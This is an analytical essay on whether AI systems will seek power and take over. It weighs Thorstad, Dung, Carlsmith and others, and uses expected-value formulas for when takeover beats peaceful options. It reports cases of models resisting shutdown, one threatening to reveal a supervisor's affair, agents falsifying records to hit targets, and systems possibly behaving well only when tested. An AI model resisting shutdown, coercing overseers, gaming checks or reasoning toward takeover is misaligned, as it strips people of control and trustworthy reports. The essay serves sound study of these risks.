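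## Thorstad's catastrophic goal pursuit

A version of the power-seeking premise has to specify how much power AI systems will seek if it is to lead to disempowerment without much help from other premises, since an agent that hires two electricians and one that overthrows governments both seek power over humans. Thorstad doubts the power-seeking argument, but he has formulated the version of the premise that he thinks it needs, which he calls catastrophic goal pursuit.

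### Three claims and a bank robbery

Thorstad's June 2026 paper on instrumental convergence separates three claims. The "values" in them are instrumental ones, such as money or survival.

- Goal realization: having certain values would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values.
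- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In 2012, Bostrom asserted goal realization and inferred goal pursuit from it. Thorstad notes that several later papers, including the 2024 survey by Bales and colleagues, define instrumental convergence as goal realization alone. Someone who accepts this version of the thesis has agreed that certain things are useful, but not that any agent will pursue them.

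Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, which shows why the second claim needs its own argument. The money would be useful to him, but his other values count against the theft. Since he would have no reason to fear prison, only those values explain why he refrains.

According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a repaired argument would have to show that an aim such as survival serves a wide range of *sets* of final goals, and explain how agents balance goals that conflict. It would also have to address the fact that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many final goals. For example, an agent that cares about human welfare, even as one goal among twenty, loses something by disempowering people.

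The third claim differs from the one before it in degree. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, so he pursues money. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because the odds of success are poor, but also because most people find ruling the world unappealing. If a survey found that 99% of people wanted a pay rise, we would learn almost nothing about how many would become dictator of the world if they could.

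The robbery example shows that each step needs separate support. It is weaker evidence about what AI systems will do, because some people do rob banks, and some rulers have conquered everything they could. Whether AI systems will resemble Thorstad or the conquerors depends on how their values form.

### The argument from misalignment

Thorstad finds the main informal support for catastrophic goal pursuit in writers such as Carlsmith, Leonard Dung, and Ngo and Bales. He calls it the argument from misalignment:

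1. People will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents.
2. Misaligned agents would probably pursue certain values so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.
3. So catastrophic goal pursuit is true.

For simplicity, Thorstad calls an agent misaligned if its goals are undesirable from a human point of view. By that standard, a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned. This definition makes premise 1 easy to believe, but premise 2 looks far-fetched. Premise 2 is believable only if "misaligned" means something much stronger, and premise 1 then needs much better evidence.

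Thorstad suggests two stronger meanings. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent gives some kinds of human disempowerment far less negative value than it should. In rapid swamping, an agent values some other goal so highly that the amount of it the agent could feasibly achieve outweighs the disempowerment.

Suppose an agent gives each new theorem a utility of 1, and its designers want it to give human disempowerment a utility of −1,000,000. Suppose also that the agent would certainly succeed if it tried to take over the world's computers, and that it could then prove some number of extra theorems.

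| Utility the agent gives to disempowerment | Extra theorems it could prove | Net utility of takeover | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000,000 | 100 | −999,900 | Refrains |
| −500,000 | 100 | −499,900 | Refrains |
| −10 | 100 | 90 | Takes over |
| −1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 | Takes over |

The agent that assigns −500,000 to disempowerment gives it only half the weight it should, but still refrains. Underweighting is therefore dangerous only when it is extreme relative to what the agent could gain, as it is for the agent that assigns −10.

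The agent that could prove 10 million theorems is a case of swamping, although it has exactly the utilities its designers wanted. The same agent would not disempower humanity if it could prove only 100 theorems. Swamping can therefore appear as a system becomes more capable, even if its goals stay the same, and tests of a weaker version would not reveal it. Designers could avoid it if they knew how to make the value of further theorems level off, or how to make the system rule out disempowerment whatever the gain.

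### Badly specified rewards

Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they often reward a system for something easier to measure. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that visibly needed water learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines the same kind of error in a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

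Thorstad replies that such errors are easy to imagine if designers have to program a goal as a bare formula, but that a superintelligent system need not receive its goals in such a primitive way. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it applied limits that the instruction had left out, refusing on the grounds that the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering.

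This is good evidence against Russell's story as a prediction about instructions, but weaker evidence about training, where a flawed reward may change what the model is disposed to do even if it fully understands what its developers wanted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites existing systems that knowingly break rules to get reward.

### Badly generalised goals

A system can also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Thorstad gives two similar cases. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and where there were many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful by chopping as fast as it could, and in new environments it destroyed the forest.

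Thorstad expects errors of this kind to become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He adds that no known error is close to the degree that catastrophic goal pursuit requires, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

The lack of a catastrophic example offers limited reassurance, since no system has yet had a realistic chance to disempower humanity. More varied training may not cover this case, because developers can correct a system's mistakes in many ordinary situations, but they cannot give it a real opportunity to take over the world and then correct it if it does.

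Some evidence also suggests that more capable AI systems do not reliably behave better. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 40 simulated work tasks in which breaking a rule helps to meet a performance target. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30, so it rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients in the database. The researchers also compared a recent model with its 2025 predecessor in each of nine model families. The rate of serious violations fell in five families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance would explain.

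Thorstad also considers the worry that developers may fail to notice bad goals because AI systems are hard to interpret and may have reasons to hide what they want. He accepts that some misalignment may escape detection but says this doesn't show that the undetected misalignment will be extreme. However, the worry also weakens his own evidence, because a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have reason to give the same humane answer about tumours that GPT-4o gave. The conversation could not have revealed such a plan, though GPT-4o was probably not hiding one.

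### Understanding morality and acting on it

The main reply to Thorstad is that an agent can understand morality without being moved by it. A successful con artist, for example, may understand trust better than his victims do. Thorstad draws this distinction himself in his 2024 paper. He thinks existing models give good evidence of moral understanding, and says that a lack of moral motivation in superintelligent systems "must be argued for, not assumed".

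Thorstad's opponents can appeal to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says roughly that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic connection. As Tarsney explains it, reasoning very well does not guarantee that a system will care about human welfare or be averse to power. The thesis therefore implies that we can't infer good motives from good understanding alone. But it gives no reason to expect bad motives in the systems that developers train, so it doesn't answer Thorstad's demand for an argument.

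In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He accepts that a system could know what honesty and harmlessness are without caring about either. But language models learn such concepts early from human writing, which makes the concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not point early humans directly at the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of it. This is a sensible reason to give Thorstad's view more weight than orthogonality alone would suggest, though it leaves open how a system would weigh human control against a very large gain.

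Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 suggest that what models say is a poor guide to what they do. Across the twelve recent models that Li and colleagues tested, the rate of serious violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. When the researchers later asked the eleven offending models to judge their own runs, seven called at least 82% of their violations unethical. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, on scenarios that had passed a screen based on its own choices. In about a fifth of them, the model usually took an action it had judged wrong. This fell to about a tenth when nothing was at stake. Of two versions of a Llama model with the same original weights, one showed a gap of this kind and the other showed none that the test could detect. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve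 models to predict their own conduct in nine evaluations. The average correlation with what they did was only 0.04 when the models had just a description of the situation, and the models tended to understate their harmful behaviour. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that three models made more attempts to send money to recipients they had said they liked, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.62. GPT-4o's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how a system would act under pressure, but faked records and similar violations also fall far short of an attempt to take over the world.

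Experiments on shutdown are more relevant. In one, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails which implied that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

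Thorstad accepts that such results show some resistance to shutdown in some situations, but replies that Schlatter's experiment used a single task involving no significant harm, and that most of the thirteen models gave little cause for concern. Researchers at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. These are good reasons not to infer catastrophic goal pursuit from the experiments. Carlsmith adds that when current models seek power in worrying ways, they mostly do so for recognisable purposes, such as finishing a task, rather than for strange long-term goals. But reassuring results are limited too, because a model that accepts shutdown when only a mathematics problem is at stake might still resist if shutdown would prevent it from achieving any of its goals.

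### Whether a small flaw is enough

The AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that disaster does not require dramatic misalignment. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It might make everyone relive the same "best" day forever. They do not expect this to happen, but they use it to argue that almost-right values could still ruin the future once a system could get exactly what it wanted and no longer had to consult people. In a related page on instrumental convergence, they add that the danger does not require any wish to harm us, since indifference would be enough.

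Indifference fits Thorstad's definition of catastrophic underweighting, because an indifferent system gives human disempowerment no weight. The novelty example describes what a system with a small flaw would do once it was in control, whereas Thorstad asks why it would take control. A system could overvalue green tea and still refuse to overpower anyone, while one that shared nearly all our values could seize power to promote them.

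Carlsmith agrees that a system with slightly flawed long-term goals would create an almost worthless future if it pursued them hard enough. He thinks the classic argument for takeover applies about as well to a system with perfect long-term goals. So he puts less emphasis on getting those goals exactly right and more on whether a system rejects opportunities to seize power, much as an honest person rejects a profitable theft. A system with that disposition could be strange or mistaken in many other ways and still be safe. But he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this disposition in systems that are smarter than humans and have alien motives.

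Thorstad is right that misalignment in general, however common, gives little reason to expect a takeover attempt. But the dramatic misalignment he asks for could consist solely of a system giving too little weight to leaving humans in control. An assistant with this flaw might still be honest, kind and careful in every ordinary task, because ordinary tasks never require it to choose whether to leave humans in control.

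### Whether the premise asks too much

Catastrophic goal pursuit concerns "a wide range" of agents. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that *some* systems will seek power with high impact, and Thorstad keeps the word "some" when he restates it. Unless it would take more than a few systems to do enough damage, catastrophic goal pursuit is stronger in this respect than the argument requires.

The word "likely" may also make the premise stronger than it needs to be. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the first superhuman agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree must reject catastrophic goal pursuit on any ordinary reading of "likely", but could still reasonably want to delay those agents until the chance was much lower. Tarsney's version of the argument fits this attitude, since it requires only that we not be highly confident that training has removed the tendency to seek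 power. He doesn't fully endorse it, because he thinks it is still unclear whether removing such tendencies will be hard.

Thorstad reasonably answers that governments and donors have committed great attention and money to existential risk from AI, and that this commitment should rest on a correspondingly strong argument. A figure of 10% needs grounds just as a figure of 60% does, and rewording the premise does not supply them. But very low figures need grounds too, including Thorstad's own 0.00002% from 2021. Showing that the arguments for a danger are weak is not enough to justify a number that small.

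Some routes to disempowerment do not involve catastrophic goal pursuit. Carlsmith and Bales both allow that many small bids for power could add up. A system might also disempower people without foreseeing it. Thorstad says that agents would have to find the disempowerment of humanity an acceptable sacrifice, but an agent cannot accept a loss it does not expect. His formal definition would still cover such an agent, because it depends only on what would follow if the agent succeeded.

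### The two tests

Catastrophic goal pursuit does better on the strength test than earlier claims about what agents will seek. It states that the power sought would be enough to cause a permanent and catastrophic loss. But "a wide range of intelligent agents" could describe agents that nobody ever builds, so the argument still needs the premise that some of them will exist. It also needs the premise that at least one attempt to take control will succeed against people and any AI systems on their side. If many agents tried at once, they might obstruct one another, but humans could still lose.

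This version's plausibility is the most disputed so far. The arguments from bad rewards and bad generalisation make some misalignment likely, but they do not show that it will be as extreme as the premise requires. Thorstad's replies rely heavily on the fact that models talk well about morality, and the evaluations show that such talk can accompany bad conduct. The most direct test would be to give a capable system a real chance of taking control, which no responsible developer could do. Developers can stage a fake opportunity, but a system capable enough to be dangerous might recognise the fake and behave well for that reason.

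## Takeover as the option an AI system would prefer

Catastrophic goal pursuit is a prediction about what a wide range of agents would do. A more cautious version of the power-seeking premise is that an AI system will try to take over if it can and if it ranks takeover above all its other options. People can accept this and still doubt that any system will ever meet both conditions.

### Dung's argument from ability

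Dung (2024), in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, makes the premise conditional on ability. He concludes that humanity will permanently lose power by 2100, and reaches this in five steps:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI, somebody will build it.
3. If somebody builds it, some AI with this capability will be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its designers want it to have.
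4. If so, some misaligned AI with this capability will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

Dung uses "capable" in a strong sense. He says that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating him, meaning that Carlsen would win if he tried. In this sense, premise 5 is almost a tautology, and only the date could make it false. Carlsmith's fifth premise left open whether people would stop the systems, and his reviewers disagreed widely about it. Dung's definition moves this unresolved dispute to premise 1, which someone who expects governments to defeat any AI system must now reject instead of premise 5.

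Dung supports premise 1 partly by analogy. Humans control the planet because they out-think other mammals, and AI systems might out-think humans in areas such as hacking and military strategy. AI systems would also run faster than brains, never tire and multiply quickly. These are good reasons to expect AI systems to be formidable opponents, but weaker reasons to expect that they would certainly win, especially against people with AI systems of their own.

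For Premise 4, the power-seeking premise, Dung argues that a system that optimizes for a goal will pursue a means to it if it believes it can achieve the means, believes the means would be useful, and expects to lose little compared with what it would gain. A system clever enough to disempower humanity should see that it can, and that doing so would free up resources and prevent interference. Dung measures the loss by the system's own goal. If that goal is to make paperclips, the system loses the paperclips it could have made with the effort spent on taking over, and a capable enough system would not need much effort.

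This accounting works for a system that wants only paperclips. But Dung's definition of misalignment also covers Thorstad's system that slightly overvalues green tea, and such a system might consider the loss of human control extremely bad. Dung considers the worry that an AI system's motives could be as mixed as a person's, and that some could discourage a grab for power. He replies that mixed motives would be hard to predict, which is no reason to expect friendly ones, and that reinforcement learning seems to give systems a clean final goal, the reward function. Turner's point that reward adjusts a network without necessarily becoming its goal counts against the second reply. Dung also allows some chance that training will produce tendencies that restrain power-seeking.

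In a related paper, *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a more modest claim. Assuming that an AI system is able to dominate humanity, they consider the argument that it would do so credible but not yet established, and they think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. They also warn that a system that reliably obeyed its operators could help them seize power, so preventing takeover by AI might make takeover by people easier.

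They answer Sharadin's objection that an extreme attempt to gain resources often serves a goal no better than a moderate one. They reply partly that goals without limits, like Bales's broadly scoped ones, gain more from extreme power than from moderate power. They add that even if power is not the best means to a goal, a system might pursue it alongside better ones, just as people stay alive mainly by drinking water but also look after their health in other ways.

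The comparison with water fits means that take little effort and do not interfere with each other. Going for a walk does not put anyone's water supply at risk, whereas an AI system that attempted a takeover and failed could lose everything its peaceful plan would have brought. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also reply that takeover should be easy for a sufficiently superior system. Their case needs this reply, so it depends heavily on how easy takeover would be.

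### What the system must be like

Dung's argument says little about the mind of the system beyond its being capable and misaligned. Carlsmith lists the further requirements in his 2024 post *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, and developed them in February 2025 in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*

Some of these conditions concern the system as an agent. It must be able to plan, and planning must drive what it does in the case at hand. It must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then stays at home. It must also consider takeover as an option. Someone fetching a coffee never thinks of conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. A sociopath might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, but would gladly do it if he did. Carlsmith finds it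 more worrying to rely on oversights like the sociopath's, because safety would then depend on a superintelligent system continuing to miss a plan it would like.

The other requirements concern the system's goals. It must care, at least in part, about what happens in the world, and it must care over a long enough period to take power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful.

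Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of these requirements, because people want assistants that can run experiments and companies. He is least sure about the time horizon. Helping a company grow over the next five years requires a fairly long one. The classic arguments often assume systems that care about the entire future, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build them. Developers could still do so by accident, for instance if a system trained to be harmless also came to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

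### When takeover beats the best alternative

A system that meets all these requirements may still prefer to leave people in control. Carlsmith compares the system's favourite takeover plan with its best option that does not involve takeover. He identifies five things that affect the choice: how much the system values success, how bad failure would be, how good the alternative is, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how much the system dislikes the actions the attempt would require.

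He presents the comparison as a diagram, but a formula can illustrate it. Let *s* be the value of a successful takeover to the system, *f* the value of a failed one, *b* the value of its best peaceful alternative and *p* the probability of success. The attempt has an expected value of *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If success is better than failure, the system prefers takeover when

*p* > (*b* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

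If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system (*s* = 1) and a failed one is worth 0 (*f* = 0), a system whose peaceful option is worth 0.9 attempts a takeover only when its chance of success is above 90%. If the peaceful option is worth 0.2, a chance above 20% is enough.

Suppose that the system dislikes lying and violence, and that this lowers the value of an attempt by *c* whether or not it succeeds. The condition becomes *p* > (*b* + *c* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). The table uses invented numbers to show how these quantities interact.

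| System | *f* | *b* | *c* | Prefers takeover if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content with the peaceful option | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 90% |
| Discontented | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| Discontented, and dreads failure | −1 | 0.2 | 0 | 60% |
| Discontented, and dislikes the means | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Content, and dislikes the means | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | No chance is high enough |

In the last row the formula gives 120%, so the system would not prefer takeover even if success were certain. The same is true of the theorem-proving agent described at the start, once its utility function penalizes seizing the computing centre.

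Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system, with a 50–50 chance of getting away with it. If she succeeded, she would have to live abroad under a false name. Leaving her scruples aside, the theft makes sense at those odds only if success would improve her life by more than getting caught would worsen it. Most people with decent jobs would say no. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime both by making it hard and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects a similar mixture to be useful with AI. Security measures can lower *p*, better treatment can raise *b*, and training can raise *c*.

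The value of success also depends on what the system would win. A ruler might want a flourishing kingdom but have no use for one he had to destroy with nuclear weapons first. If a system needed allies with different goals, it would have to share the winnings.

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose making systems value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such a system would choose $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of taking over everything and gets nothing if it fails. If it valued all resources equally, it would stay peaceful only if offered more than half of everything. If value instead rose with the square root of its share, an offer of a little over a quarter would be enough, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training models to be risk-averse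 also increased their preference for immediate rewards, and cautions against using this training as a safety measure until researchers understand such connections.

### How patience and the threat of shutdown affect the choice

The formula treats takeover as a single gamble. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the choice over time. In this model, an AI agent earns the same reward at every step, but while people control it, there is some chance at each step that they will permanently switch it off. The agent can instead take control, which carries a one-time penalty but permanently removes the risk of shutdown.

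With a discount rate of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, staying peaceful is worth about 50 steps of reward to the agent and having control is worth 99. It therefore takes over unless the takeover carries a penalty of more than about 49 steps of reward. An agent with a discount rate of 0.9 would stay peaceful even if there were no penalty, because the discounted later gain would be smaller than the one step of reward it would lose during the takeover.

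Saklakov concludes that without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a capable agent with a long enough horizon will choose confrontation by default. But he assumes that takeover never fails. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the patient agent would need about a 51% chance of success to choose confrontation, even if it had no other downside. If people also reduced the risk of shutdown to 0.1% per step, peace would be worth about 91 steps of reward and the required chance would rise to 92%. The threat of shutdown therefore makes takeover more attractive in this model. But shutdown is also the main way for people to correct a system that goes wrong, so it would be dangerous to keep the peace by promising never to use it.

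### Why the classic argument needs an easy takeover

Bostrom and Yudkowsky seldom discuss these trade-offs in detail. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith says this is because they have in mind systems that can take over the world very easily and by many different routes.

If takeover is easy, *p* is close to 1, and the system hardly needs to consider what would happen if it failed. If there are many routes to takeover, the system's scruples matter less, because it can probably find a route they do not rule out. For example, a system with a firm rule against killing might do something that kills people but falls outside its own definition of killing. In these conditions, the system will prefer takeover if it values the result even slightly more than its best alternative. Tarsney similarly finds that near-absolute power is so valuable that it attracts almost any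 agent that is not already satisfied.

Bostrom imagines a system that conquers the world to check that it has really made its paperclips. Suppose the system is almost sure of its count, so the peaceful option is worth 0.999 to it. A takeover that was certain to succeed and had no downside would be worth 1, so the system would prefer it. But if there were a 1% chance that people would respond by shutting the system down and destroying the paperclips, the attempt would be worth only 0.99, and the system would choose the peaceful option.

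An AI system may not prefer takeover even if takeover would be very easy. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with their family. Conquering the world would make them more certain of getting the paperclip but would take a month away from home, so they stay home. A defender of the classic argument can reply that a powerful enough agent could conquer the world without missing any time with its family, but this assumes even greater powers.

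If takeover would not be easy, whether a system prefers it depends on how much it would gain by succeeding, how much it would lose by failing, and whether it objects to the available methods. If its only routes involve deceiving people and hacking into data centres, training it against deception and hacking might be enough to keep it from choosing takeover, even if the training was imprecise. Carlsmith adds in 2025 that developers with good control over a system's inhibitions could also give it an inhibition against taking over. Whether they will have such control is an open question, and the tests in which models broke rules they endorsed give some reason to doubt it.

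In a comment under the 2024 post, Carlsmith says that for systems without an easy route to takeover, he sees no "very clean argument for expecting problematic power-seeking". He instead sees a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. He also calls the discussion of instrumental convergence in his 2021 report one of its weakest parts. The concession is substantial because that report deliberately covered systems well short of superintelligence.

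One reader of the post expects the peaceful option to be worth almost nothing to AI systems, because their values would hardly overlap with ours and we could not credibly promise them a share of the future. If *b* is barely above *f*, even a small chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile, and the classic conclusion follows without assuming that takeover would be easy.

### Does the argument prove too much?

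The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks AI systems would do much better to sell their work, buy what they wanted and stay within the law than to attempt a takeover. In an April 2024 comment on Dung's paper, he objected that the argument from instrumental convergence proves too much. If powerful agents tried to take over the world whenever their goals differed from other people's, such attempts would be common. People's goals do differ, and large countries are very powerful, yet they rarely try. Barnett thinks this is mostly because war is costly and risky compared with trade, a comparison Bales also makes.

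An obvious reply is that no person or country has had an easy path to world domination. Dung says that humans cannot disempower humanity and that some would plausibly try if they could. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and think that many people would take control if they could do so securely.

Barnett had anticipated this reply. We can pick out a group of people who together own more than 99% of the world's wealth and could take over if they united. They do not take over, largely because they are not united, and AI systems might not be either.

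The example does not show that an agent with an easy path to takeover would hold back, because nobody can decide on the group's behalf and so the group has never faced that choice. It is better evidence that combined strength means little without coordination, which matters if takeover would require many AI systems. The objection is much weaker against a single system that could take over alone, since human history contains no comparable case.

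But Dung's answer to Barnett also narrows the claim. He finds it plausible that a unified human agent would try to take control if it had enough power and did not care at all about other people's freedom or welfare. He thinks the behaviour of a less unified agent, or one that cared somewhat about others, would be hard to predict. Premise 4 therefore depends on a further claim, that at least one of the capable systems will be about as indifferent to people as the unified agent he imagines.

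Another part of Barnett's argument survives the reply. In a later comment on Carlsmith's 2024 post, he points out that takeover can be easy and still not be worthwhile. An AI system might calculate that conquering the world would leave it one paperclip worse off than trading, and he argues that the benefits of conquest over compromise can shrink as conquest becomes easier. In terms of the formula, *b* may rise along with *p*. This is possible, but it offers little assurance, because when a system is sure to win, a small change in the losses from fighting or the terms of trade could change which option it prefers.

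Wars can also start when neither side wants one. Another reader of Dung's paper imagined AI systems that put their chance of winning at 99% while humans put their own at 50%. Each side might then demand more than the other would grant. Barnett accepted that such a war was plausible but denied that it was the default. He also conceded, in reply to a different critic, that his objection does not cover a lawful and peaceful process in which people hand over control voluntarily. A system that could persuade people to do this might gain everything it wanted from takeover without the losses of a war.

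### How close the condition is

The conditional premise does well on the plausibility test. If a system chooses the option it expects to be best, and that option is takeover, it will attempt takeover almost by definition. The premise requires no assumption about what most goals are like, and it is consistent with Thorstad's bank robbery example because his objections to theft are part of the comparison. Dung's version is less secure because it bases the preference for takeover on ability and misalignment alone.

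Neither version passes the strength test until some system meets the condition. Even then, an attempt may fail. The discontented system in the table, for example, would try to take power with a 30% chance of success. Dung avoids this problem by requiring a system that would succeed if it tried, which is a more demanding condition.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system could take over alone if progress were very fast. In 2025, his best guess was that even a minimal superintelligence could break through the best security of the time, and that several routes to takeover would then become quite plausible. But slightly weaker AI systems would already have improved security by the time such a system arrived, and they might be watching it. He worries more that several systems could take control together. He expects AI development to lead by default to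 a point where people keep power only because they restrict what AI systems can do or because the systems do not choose to take it.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report does not put existing systems at that point. On future risk, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still cited, in October 2026, Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be very sure either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

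The best time to influence whether AI systems prefer takeover may therefore be before takeover becomes easy. Forethought, the organisation that published Thornley and MacAskill's proposal, accepts that paying AI systems not to rebel would fail with systems almost certain to win, but thinks it would probably work with earlier ones. Carlsmith hopes that people can use those earlier systems to improve security and alignment research before stronger ones arrive. This requires the earlier systems to prefer helping, even when sabotaging the work might give them or their successors a better chance of taking over later.

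## Whether most systems must seek power or only a few

The phrase "AI systems will seek power" could mean that nearly every capable AI system would prefer takeover to its other options, or that only one in a thousand would. It also leaves open whether the systems that tried would succeed. Three claims therefore need separating, and in each, seeking power means making a serious attempt to take control from people, not just buying computing time within a budget.

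- Typical: AI systems above a certain level of ability typically seek power.
- Some: at least one AI system that people use will seek power.
- Enough: the AI systems that seek power will together be strong enough to overcome everyone who resists them, including other AI systems.

Only the "enough" claim leads directly to the conclusion that humans are disempowered. It can be false even if power-seeking is typical, because most of the systems may be weak or get in one another's way. It can also be true when power-seeking is not typical, if a single power-seeking system is far stronger than everyone else.

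### Claims about systems and claims about goals

Carlsmith's fourth premise is about some systems. His fifth premise, that some of their power-seeking adds up to the disempowerment of nearly everyone, is a version of "enough". Dung's 2024 argument also concerns only some misaligned system, but it needs no separate premise for "enough" because its strong sense of "capable" already guarantees success.

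Writers on instrumental convergence make claims that sound more like the "typical" version of the premise. Bostrom writes of many intelligent agents, Thorstad's strict premise covers "a wide range" of them, and Turner and colleagues prove results about most reward functions. But even if most possible goals favoured seeking power, developers could build a thousand systems whose goals all came from the minority that didn't. And if only 1% of possible goals favoured it, but developers drew a thousand goals at random, about ten of their systems would still seek power. So a theorem about most goals is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish the "some" version.

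In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc agrees with Thorstad that instrumental convergence does not establish how far AI systems would go in pursuing power. Svarc argues that showing a threat to humanity would require a much stronger thesis, that for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power even if this destroyed humanity would give a system its best chance of achieving its goals overall.

Svarc is right that nobody has established this. But it is again a claim about typical goals, and there may be a danger even if it is false. If destructive power-seeking were the best policy for only one plausible goal in a thousand, somebody might still build a system with that goal.

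### What tests of typical systems can show

Evidence about typical systems bears directly on the "typical" claim but much less directly on the other two. Most of the models in Schlatter's shutdown experiment gave little cause for concern, which is reasonable evidence against a general tendency. But three usually resisted, which shows that some models resist shutdown in some circumstances. The most capable systems matter most for the "enough" claim, and those were the ones that resisted, although resisting shutdown to finish some mathematics problems is very different from trying to take control.

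The claim that some systems would seek power is hard to rule out by testing. Suppose one system in 1,000 would seek power. Testers who examined 1,000 independently built systems would have a 37% chance of finding none that would. To exclude a rate that high with 95% confidence, they would need to examine about 3,000 systems and find none, even if their tests never missed a case.

If all the systems were copies of one model, one good test would cover them all. But if one copy could pass the test by deception, the others probably could too.

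### Independent systems and copies

Suppose developers independently build 1,000 systems, each with a 0.1% chance of seeking power. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With 10,000 systems, it is above 99.9%, even though on average only ten of them would seek power.

Now suppose that the 1,000 systems are all copies of one model, which has the same 0.1% chance of seeking power. The chance that at least one copy seeks power is then also 0.1%, but if one does, they all do.

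Both cases average one power-seeking system per 1,000, but the chances are spread differently. This matters because we don't know how many such systems it would take to overcome the rest. The table adds an intermediate case, in which ten independent models have 100 copies each.

| How the 1,000 systems are related | Chance that at least 1 seeks power | Chance that at least 100 do | Chance that at least 500 do |
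|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Ten models, 100 copies of each | 1% | 1% | Practically zero |
| Copies of one model | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If a single power-seeking system is enough, the independent systems are by far the most dangerous. If it takes 100, the ten models are. If it takes half of all systems, only copies of one model pose an appreciable risk. When systems are independent, a few are likely to seek power, but they would be outnumbered. With copying, power-seeking is unlikely, but a united majority would take part if it happened.

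There are good reasons to expect companies to largely copy existing models and methods. Training a leading model costs far more than running another copy of it, so most companies would rather license an existing model than train their own. Those that compete have reason to imitate methods that have already worked. Carlsmith notes that safety properties can be correlated even when developers do not coordinate, since alignment may be easy or hard for everyone. If every developer uses a training method with the same hidden flaw, systems from different companies may fail together.

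But even exact copies may not act alike, because companies give them different instructions and further training, and they meet different situations. If only a rare input triggers power-seeking, 1,000 copies provide 1,000 chances of meeting it, much as independent systems would. The copies may also be rivals. If each wants to keep itself running and computers are scarce, their similarity gives them a reason to compete, just as people go to war despite being much alike. So anyone who argues that copying would produce a united majority must also give a reason to think the copies would want compatible things.

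### How a few could be enough

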